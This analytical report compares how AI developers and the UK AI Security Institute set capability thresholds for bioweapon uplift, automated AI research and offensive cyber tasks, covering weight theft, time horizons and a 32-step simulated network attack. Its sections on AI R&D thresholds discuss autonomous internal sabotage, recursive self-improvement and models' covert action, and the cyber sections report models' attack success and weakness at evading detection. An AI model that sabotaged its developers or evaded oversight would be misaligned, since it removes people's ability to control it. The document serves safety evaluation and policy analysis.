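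Automated tests avoid the shortage but measure something narrower. On an RNA sequence design task, Anthropic compared the model with 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. One of the model's eight attempts produced a better design than any of theirs. But the people worked alone for no more than three hours, and Anthropic treats success on the task as necessary but not sufficient evidence of the ability to design new biological sequences.

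The most relevant comparison would be with teams in state weapons programmes, but these programmes are secret, and states don't publish their staff's success rates or lend out their teams. The American laboratory that ran the Nth Country Experiment could check the physicists' design against its own knowledge of nuclear weapons. An AI company has no set of correct answers for new biological weapons and could not safely create one, which is partly why Anthropic used a defensive exercise about rice. The exercise is safer, but nobody knows how closely performance on it tracks the ability to develop a weapon.

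The trials are also short, whereas real weapons programmes take months or years and include many failed experiments. Mythos 5 was weakest at recovering from errors, which matters most in long projects and is difficult to measure in 16 hours. A longer trial could make the model look less capable than the rice exercise did, or more capable if the teams learned to work around its mistakes.

### Who gets the help and who steals the model

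The people a model would help may differ from those its security has to keep out. For novices, the main worry is that many ordinary users will get past the safeguards, but few of them could steal the model's weights. Expert teams can disguise their requests, and some may have the support of a state that can break into a company's computers.

Experts can disguise harmful questions more easily than novices because their questions look like ordinary research. Anthropic gives this as a reason for launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A filter aimed at novices can focus on questions about known weapons, but one aimed at experts has to cover much of advanced biology, so it also blocks many legitimate scientists. Separate access for vetted users reduces this problem, but it also gives malicious users who can pass the vetting a way around the filter.

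For theft, developers often refer to a scale that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. It has five security levels (SL), each based on the strongest attackers that the security should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading hacking organisations, such as state intelligence agencies |
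| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

These levels describe an attacker's skill at breaking into computers, not at making weapons. A team of recent PhDs with a few million dollars might be able to use a CB-2 model but have no chance of defeating SL4 security. The team could still get a copy from a state or criminal group that had stolen the weights.

For models past CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4. The exact level should depend on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by credible rules of their own. This is sensible because the security a model needs depends on who might want it as well as on whom it would help.

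Anthropic kept its ASL-3 security for Mythos 5. It acknowledged that a determined attempt by a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such states were prioritizing this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market.

The change from help to substitution matters most here because the May wording leaves out state programmes that already have their own specialists and would use a model only to work faster. Those states are also among the attackers most likely to succeed in stealing a model. A model can therefore be useful to the most capable thieves and still be below the threshold at which Anthropic recommends security against them.

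## Job roles as thresholds for automated AI research

Thresholds for automated AI research refer to the company's own staff, whereas weapons thresholds refer to outsiders who might misuse a model. A model that could do the staff's work might speed up the development of its successors until oversight could no longer keep up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all measure their models against both researchers' jobs and the pace of AI progress, and a model can meet one standard without meeting the other.

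### The entry-level researcher

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024. A model would reach it if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", or if it caused "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in the computing power used for training with improvements that get more out of the same computing power. The remote-only condition presumably excluded tasks that require being in an office, since a remote worker deals with colleagues through text, code and calls, as a model can.

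Anthropic planned to judge the first ability by performance on "representative tasks". It also set an easier checkpoint, which a model would reach if it could independently do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that failed at these tasks could hardly do a researcher's whole job, so Anthropic considered failure enough to rule out the full threshold. The length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, is called its time horizon.

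The two abilities in this threshold differed greatly in severity. Doing a junior researcher's work might only add cheap labour, but dramatic acceleration meant two years of progress in one. In March 2025 Anthropic made them separate thresholds. AI R&D-4 covered the junior researcher and required ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. AI R&D-5 covered dramatic acceleration and required at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to protect against theft by states. The new definition of AI R&D-4 no longer mentioned representative tasks.

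In May 2025 Anthropic explained that the danger at AI R&D-4 came from AI systems carrying out "autonomous internal sabotage", and generally did not depend on theft. The job title therefore represented a concern about whether such a system could be trusted, probably because a system that did a researcher's work would also need much of a researcher's access.

### Writing the code without filling the post

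A model can write most of a junior researcher's code and still be far from replacing them. In this invented example, the researcher works 40 hours a week:

| Work | Hours | Share the model can do alone | Hours replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Running and debugging experiments | 8 | 50% | 4 |
| Interpreting results | 6 | 20% | 1.2 |
| Choosing what to try next | 6 | 10% | 0.6 |
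| Total | 40 | about 60% | 23.8 |

The model writes 90 percent of the code but does only about 60 percent of the job. To "fully automate" the job, it must do all of it, so whether it meets the threshold depends on the parts it does worst.

Errors also build up over a project. Suppose a project involves 20 independent decisions, and the model gets each one right 95 percent of the time but never notices a mistake. It would complete about 36 percent of projects without an error (0.95²⁰). A junior researcher who is right only 85 percent of the time, but catches and fixes nine in ten of their mistakes, would complete about 74 percent with no errors left (0.985²⁰). The researcher would therefore complete about twice as many projects correctly, despite scoring lower than the model on a test of single decisions.

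The job also changes as the tools improve. Once a model writes most of the code, a company has less reason to hire juniors to write it and more reason to hire them to check the model's work. The entry-level job then consists mostly of whatever the model can't do, so the threshold rises as models improve. Anthropic could have prevented this by defining the job as it was on a particular date, but it didn't.

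A model that can only write code cannot fill a junior researcher's job, but it may still contribute more than an additional junior researcher would, because it can write code for everyone in the company at once.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. The company added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult", and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already noted the problem in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

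As with the novice threshold, good test results are weak evidence that a model has crossed this one, because a model that succeeds at tasks lasting a few hours may still be unable to do a research job. Once a model does well on the tests, someone who knows the job has to judge whether the model could do it. Anthropic's employees know an entry-level job there best, and outsiders cannot easily check their judgment.

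Anthropic partly avoided the question of whether its model could hold a junior post. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 with the February announcement. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had introduced the year before, and a written case about misaligned models, which was much the same as the case in the sabotage reports. Writing the reports anyway was a sensible response to the uncertainty, but it meant that the job-role threshold made little difference to what Anthropic had to do.

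The current policy doesn't mention the entry-level researcher. Anthropic now has a separate threshold for sabotage, which covers systems that a company relies on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The systems must also be moderately able to pursue goals on their own and act covertly, enough to make catastrophic sabotage plausible. A model could reach this threshold long before it could replace any employee, because the threshold depends partly on what people let the model do.

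### The whole staff

Anthropic's current threshold for automated research covers systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. It applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now Anthropic tests only AI research, where it expects models to be strongest and their abilities easier to assess. Faster AI progress could also quickly lead to the other dangers.

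A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model that could do every junior job but no senior one would have crossed AI R&D-4 but would fail this much harder test. Like the rewritten CB-2, the new wording concerns the people who are hardest to replace. Anthropic accepts that it may be sensible to add earlier or more measurable thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

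A threshold based on replacing all researchers avoids the need to define what a junior researcher does. But the ability is no easier to test, since Anthropic is unlikely to send its researchers home for six months to see whether a model can replace them. The cost limit also means that a model can cross the threshold without improving. Suppose the research staff cost $1 billion a year and a model could do all their work for $6 billion. That would be too expensive to meet the threshold, but if the price of computing then fell by a quarter, the same model would cost $4.5 billion and qualify.

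A model that crosses the threshold can oblige Anthropic to slow down. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that the catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors' precautions if all of them have strong ones. Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole adopt controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from using the model to cause a catastrophe.

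### Nine times and 81 times

The other way to meet the threshold is to double the rate of AI progress. Anthropic gives an example in which training compute triples every year and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective scale-up is then:

3 × 3 = 9 times a year

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, and the second year multiplies the gains of the first:

9 × 9 = 81 times a year

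At the normal rate, effective compute triples twice in a year, a 9-fold increase, so at double the rate it triples four times, an 81-fold increase. Because progress compounds, an 18-fold increase would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

The baseline matters because doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly growth factor. In 2024 Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown by about 35 times a year since 2018, multiplying yearly factors of 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training. Doubling that rate would mean growth of 35², or 1,225, times a year, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

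Even without the improvements made after training, the 2024 estimate is nearly 12 times a year (4.2 × 2.8), compared with 9 in the newer example. If effective compute grew a hundredfold in one year, that would be 2.1 times the normal rate with a baseline of 9 but 1.9 times with a baseline of 12, which puts the same year on different sides of the threshold. Anthropic presents the 9 only as an illustration, so the comparison depends on the baseline its evaluators choose.

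Anthropic has had to clarify the wording repeatedly. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant progress. In July it considered a harder case, in which AI progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools bring it back up to the old rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without the tools, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might well continue without accelerating.

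That decision fits the threshold's purpose, which is to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. But it leaves out the danger that AI tools already contributing half of all progress could produce a sudden acceleration if whatever was slowing progress went away. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

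Under the current wording, progress must have doubled in speed, or Anthropic must expect it to. The doubling is measured against both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, in a way that makes further acceleration likely.

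### Doubled productivity

Researchers who work twice as fast do not necessarily double the rate of progress. Progress also depends on computing power, which requires chips, electricity and money. Researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, and many of their extra ideas may be redundant or worse.

Anthropic's example can be extended to show the difference. In this table, training compute still triples every year, and researchers affect only the algorithms:

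| | Gain from algorithms | Total scale-up | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 3 times | 9 times | 1 |
| Productivity doubles, algorithmic progress is 1.4 times as fast | 4.7 times | 14 times | 1.2 |
| Productivity doubles, algorithmic progress is twice as fast | 9 times | 27 times | 1.5 |
| Algorithmic progress is three times as fast | 27 times | 81 times | 2 |

Doubling productivity would raise the overall rate by only half, even if algorithmic progress kept pace with productivity. If algorithmic progress grew with the square root of productivity, as in the row with 1.4, researchers would have to become nine times as productive to double the overall rate. The square root is only an assumption, and AI might also help with designing chips or raising money. But a company that declared the threshold crossed because its staff said in a survey that they felt twice as productive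 would probably be far too early.

### OpenAI's assistants

OpenAI's thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement also combine jobs and rates. A model reaches the High level if its effect, compared with what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024, is equivalent to giving every one of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". OpenAI intends this as an early milestone and requires only stronger security when a model reaches it.

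OpenAI's threshold may be easier to reach than AI R&D-4 was, even though it refers to a mid-career engineer rather than a junior one. It measures the total help a model gives, so the model does not have to do anyone's whole job. A model that writes code superbly but interprets results badly could help as much as a human assistant who is decent at both. The baseline is also tied to a fixed date, so it does not change as researchers get better tools.

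It is still hard to tell when a model has provided that much help, because nobody has run OpenAI with a human assistant for every researcher and evaluators have to imagine the comparison. OpenAI judged o3 and o4-mini, the first models it assessed under this version of its framework, to be below High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response that criticises other parts of the framework, finds this threshold "not too high", arguing that models below it aren't frightening in this respect.

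The early sign of OpenAI's Critical level is the superhuman research-scientist agent. The late sign is that a model causes a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace (four weeks, in OpenAI's example) must be sustainable for several months.

OpenAI sets its threshold at five times the earlier rate of progress, compared with two times for Anthropic. Waiting for this late sign could be dangerous. If each generation took four weeks, a company that watched for three months to be sure would go through about three generations before the halt in development that OpenAI has promised.

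### Google's teams

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two Critical Capability Levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

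"Any team" could mean every team or at least one. A model that could replace a small group working on training data, but not the group that designs new models, would qualify only if it means at least one. "Every team" seems more likely, because Google recommends "exceptional security" at this level and warns that whoever had such a model could quickly develop far more powerful ones. Google's threshold would then resemble Anthropic's replacement test, although a model that cost three times as much as the staff would probably meet only Anthropic's.

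Google recommends somewhat weaker security for the acceleration level. It expects faster progress to come from models combined with a company's own systems and working methods, so someone who stole only the weights would get less of the benefit. Google may also use its own rate of progress as evidence for both levels. It doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, whereas an attacker seeking a weapon may try harder than the evaluators to get a dangerous result out of a model.

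| | Anchor based on jobs | Anchor based on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All research scientists and engineers, within five times the cost | Twice the earlier rate |
| OpenAI, High | A mid-career engineer as assistant to every researcher | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist | Five times the 2024 rate, for several months |
| Google, acceleration | None | "Substantially" faster than historical rates |
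| Google, automation | Any research team, at comparable cost | None |

### Evidence about jobs

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. By Anthropic's index, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from below 1 percent in February, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) reports that people still supervise this work and that none of it counted as fully autonomous.

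Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a weakness if those models overrate work like their own. An index with categories can also make change look more sudden than it is, because a small improvement in the model can move many tasks into "leads" at once if they were all just below the threshold. Even a score of 100 percent would not meet the replacement test if every task still needed a supervisor.

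In September 2026 OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* to have built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The word "intern" suggests someone below Anthropic's old entry-level researcher, but a human intern also learns the work and may be hired permanently. None of OpenAI's thresholds mentions an intern, so the claim doesn't establish whether the system has the effect of a mid-career assistant.

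### Evidence about the pace

In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the rate of progress. In November, METR published a study that puts the company much closer to such a doubling. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to results from unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and interviews with staff.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had before October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and did not think growth in computing power explained it.

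The interval includes 2, so the study doesn't show whether Anthropic has doubled its rate of progress. METR compared the current rate with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest extended rate as its baseline. METR cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the fastest extended rate was 20 percent higher than METR's baseline, the estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. METR also measured progress on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate how much the models have improved.

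In informal polls, some Anthropic employees gave much higher figures, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. This need not contradict METR's estimate. If algorithmic progress grew with the square root of productivity and computing power grew as usual, a twelvefold productivity gain would raise the overall rate of progress to only about 2.2 times normal. People may also overestimate how much time a tool saves them.

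Outsiders cannot verify much of this because Anthropic could redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands against its own policy.

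METR also found that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training new models, but that the pace could increase further. The company is therefore close to doubling its rate of progress even though the model is far from replacing its staff. Karnofsky anticipated something like this when he allowed that models might speed up research by complementing researchers instead of copying them.

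An acceleration of 1.9 times is borderline for Anthropic. It would probably count as "substantially" faster under Google's acceleration level, but it is far below the fivefold rate at OpenAI's Critical level.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to show that its model was below the threshold, which would have been very difficult with an estimate this close to it. The current threshold applies only if Anthropic determines that the model has met it, so the same uncertainty now makes it easier for Anthropic to carry on.

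### A measure without a job title

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that the industry agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of ten.

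Measuring perplexity avoids arguments about what a junior researcher does or how much an assistant helps. But perplexity doesn't show what a model can do in a laboratory or a company, so someone still has to decide which value is dangerous. OpenAI suggests basing the first limit on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and finds that this gets harder as models improve.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at research while its perplexity stayed the same.

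## The UK AI Security Institute's skill levels for cyber tasks

Unlike perplexity, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI's) measures of how well models carry out cyberattacks use people as a reference. UK AISI began by sorting test tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them, and it now also measures how long the tasks would take a human expert. Cyberattacks are a good field for checking whether tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models, because a model can attempt the task itself in a sealed environment and a program can check whether it succeeded. With weapons, evaluators have to infer success from a written plan.

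### Four levels of experience

Most of the tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute gives the current levels and the number of tasks at each, in a set of 70 that it uses to compare models over time:

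| Level | Who could typically solve the task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little knowledge of cybersecurity, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with roughly 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

The technical non-expert resembles the novice in the weapons thresholds, who also has some relevant training. When the American and British institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), they used an earlier version of the scale with two more levels above expert, for moderately and well-resourced nation states. None of the tasks went above the expert level, so the tests did not cover the tier closest to an expert team.

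The person who creates or adapts a task proposes its level, and a researcher at the institute then adjusts the ratings to make them consistent. For 15 tasks from a public competition, the reviewers could also see how the contestants had done. Reviewers rate each of a task's skills separately, so one task can be at apprentice level for exploiting a weakness and at non-expert level for networking. A level is therefore an expert's estimate of what a person would need, not the result of testing apprentices on the task. The two institutes caution that the tasks may not reflect the real work of the people the levels are named after.

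Years of experience make the levels sound more exact than they are. The UK AI Security Institute's trends report puts apprentices at less than one year of experience, not one to three. It puts expert tasks at ten years or more. The UK government's press release about the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, puts them at "up to 10 years". These inconsistencies don't affect the test results, but they would matter if a law or company policy adopted the levels as a threshold.

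### Success rates by level

| Date | Model | Non-expert | Apprentice | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Best available | | Under 9% | None |
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 90% | 36% | None |
| December 2024 | o1 | 79% | 36% | None |
| Late 2025 | Best available | | About 50% | Some |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | | | 73% |

No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in nearly three quarters of its attempts.

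The rows are not fully comparable. In the two 2024 tests, a task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, whereas the later figures are averages over all attempts. A model with a 5 percent chance on each attempt has a 40 percent chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so the 2024 scoring is much more generous. Mythos Preview, however, could use up to 50 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) on each attempt at an expert task, 20 times the usual limit.

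There are also few tasks at each level. A month after the first test, the two institutes' report on o1, US AISI (2024), listed the same Claude model's score on apprentice tasks as 46 percent instead of 36. With 13 tasks at that level, the difference is little more than one task.

Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities for AI developers, found a similar jump on its own hard tasks. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports a success rate that stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60 percent by late autumn. Average success rates have thus risen first on the tasks that require less human experience.

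### Whether models fail in the expected order

Average success rates match the skill levels better than results on individual tasks do. In the 2024 tests, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a practitioner-level task but failed more than half of the apprentice-level ones. OpenAI's o1 failed a non-expert task in all ten attempts, while two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet each solved it once in ten attempts. In 2025, models began to complete expert-level tasks, but even the best failed about half of their attempts at apprentice-level tasks.

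The clearest published results are for Cybench, a public set of 40 competition challenges on which US AISI also tested o1. Each challenge comes with the time that the first successful human team took. Grouping the results by that time gives:

| Time taken by the first human team | Challenges | Solved by o1 at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 minutes | 12 | 12 |
| 29 to 75 minutes | 12 | 6 |
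| 78 minutes to about 25 hours | 16 | 0 |

Human time predicted o1's results perfectly at the two extremes but not at all in the middle group. There, the challenges o1 solved had taken people about 50 minutes on average, slightly longer than the 45 minutes for those it failed. Differences in subject don't fully explain the mismatch. Of two cryptography challenges in the group, o1 solved one in every attempt, though it took people 42 minutes, and never solved the other, which took them 29.

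Some of this disorder may come from the human solution times. The first team to finish may have been unusually large or skilled, and Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* warns that times from different competitions aren't reliably comparable because each competition attracts different teams.

More recent tests on real software and devices also produced an unexpected order. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on 226 challenges:

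| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. The bands reflect Irregular's predictions of difficulty, not years of experience. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the company bases these predictions on features of the target, such as how much scrutiny its code has already had and how strong its defences are. The challenges have no planted weakness, so nobody knows the solution in advance, and Irregular accepts that a single prediction can be wrong. Some medium challenges may have been harder than predicted. But the predictions held for the elite challenges, which neither model could solve, and human solve time was similarly predictive for the longest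 Cybench challenges.

Irregular's scale for multi-step attacks also rates how difficult attacks are for people, from newcomers to experts. Irregular says in *Introducing SOLVE+* that it does this because difficulty for models is a "less established concept", and that a model's performance may be uneven even within one narrow skill.

Imperfect ordering of tasks by difficulty matters most when evaluators conclude from a model's failure on easy tasks that it can't do harder ones, as Anthropic did with its old checkpoint for AI research. This inference is safe when the harder task includes the easy ones. It is weaker when an expert-level cyber task is only ranked above the apprentice tasks a model failed, because the model may solve it without any of the skills those tasks required.

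### From years of experience to hours of work

Named levels are also a crude way to track progress. The gap between an apprentice and a practitioner has no defined size, and a model that already solves every task at one level can't show further improvement there. The institute therefore also reports time horizons, which measure the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

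The institute took this method from METR. METR fits an S-shaped curve, known as a logistic curve, to each model's successes and failures, using the logarithm of human time. The curve has this form:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)ᵇ

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The time a person needs is t, the 50% horizon is h, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. These two invented models have the same 50% horizon of 60 minutes but different values of b:

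| Human time | Model with b = 1 | Model with b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 80% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 240 minutes | 20% | 6% |

The 80% horizon is 15 minutes for the first model and 30 for the second. The first is less reliable on short tasks but more likely to succeed on long ones, so the choice of success rate can change which model looks more capable. An attacker who can easily retry may care most about the horizon at a 50% success rate or even lower. The 80% horizon is more relevant if a failed attempt would alert the target.

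In an example from UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a budget of 2.5 million tokens would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks like the institute's that take experts 16 minutes.

To measure progress, the institute also fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. These rates correspond to growth of about 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold a year. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. The institute calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's results for software tasks.

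Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A horizon that doubled every 4.7 months would take nearly two years to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours. Mythos Preview came out about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed each of the institute's six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best cyber models of its time. The institute says it is unclear whether the two models are an exception or part of a faster trend.

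The longest task takes 12 hours, so the institute can't measure how quickly Mythos Preview's success would fall on longer ones. It keeps the token limit low partly because, without the limit, models succeed so often that the horizon "become[s] impossible to calculate". METR similarly warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For the strongest models, a time horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks evaluators have and how many tokens they allow.

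### Why hours are still a human measure

A time horizon measures a model's ability by how long tasks take human experts. UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the best models.

If all of these times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. If the experts overestimated the times for only the long tasks, recent models would look more capable than they are and progress would look faster than it is. Underestimating only those times would have the opposite effect.

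The method also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. This is often true on average, as the Cybench results show, but the institute calls time horizons "inexact predictors" because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and have no trouble with others that people find hard. For example, a model may easily check ten thousand lines of records, which would take a person a long time, but struggle with a short task that depends on one unusual insight.

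Measuring tasks in hours also leaves out the experience they require, which the named levels include. A task that takes an expert ten minutes may be impossible for an apprentice, however long they work on it. A time horizon therefore can't show whether a model has replaced ten years of experience or only saved an expert a morning's work. A threshold about helping novices would still need to specify who could do the task without the model.

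### The 32-step network attack

Capture-the-flag challenges mostly test one skill at a time, but a real attack requires many steps in the right order. To test this, the institute built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

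| Model | Finished | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | 22 of 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | |

The average for the first version of Mythos Preview combines finished attempts with much shorter ones. If each finished attempt counts as 32 steps, the other seven averaged only about 18, not far beyond Opus 4.6. The model often stalled at about the same step as its predecessor, but it could finish when it got past that point.

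A success rate of three in ten could be enough for an attacker who can retry, since ten independent attempts would give a 97 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). UK AISI put the cost of a full-length attempt with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so repeated attempts with a similarly priced model would cost far less than 20 hours of an expert's time. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one less likely to succeed.

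The simulation has no such defenders. It also begins after the attacker has gained access to the network, and it doesn't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access, but the institute can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders, which the institute is developing.

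This omission could matter a lot, because models may be relatively bad at avoiding detection. In Irregular's tests of single skills, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but in only 52 percent of attempts at avoiding detection. That was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent, although the other skills had improved.

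Finishing the simulation also doesn't show that a model matches an expert team. The 20-hour estimate is for one expert, and the institute has not reported a team's results for comparison. Irregular estimates that a real operation can take an expert weeks or months. On Irregular's scale, tasks that would need a team of world-class experts score above 10, and the company knows of no existing evaluation that comes close to that.

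A long operation can be hard even when each step is fairly easy. Irregular scored a public ten-step imitation of attacks by a Russian state group at 5.4, which corresponds to an experienced researcher, but no single step scored above 3.4, which is within a newcomer's range. Much of the difficulty came from combining the steps and keeping the whole plan coherent. A model might therefore do well on tasks at every one of the institute's skill levels and still fail at an operation made up of fairly easy tasks.

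Later results from the institute support the same conclusion. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 at all four skill levels but got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5 in the 32-step attack. The institute treats this as weak evidence because it has few simulations of this kind. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacks the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

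The institute's second simulation, Cooling Tower, involves industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

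## OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold and GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's skill levels and time horizons describe a cyber task by the people who could do it. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity instead describes the task and its targets, and mentions people only in requiring that the model work without their help. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had met this threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

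### The High and Critical levels

A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold in either of two ways. The first is to find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits (methods of attack that use those flaws) of "all severity levels". The model may use tools but must work without human help. Hardened systems are those with extra defences. The second way is to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

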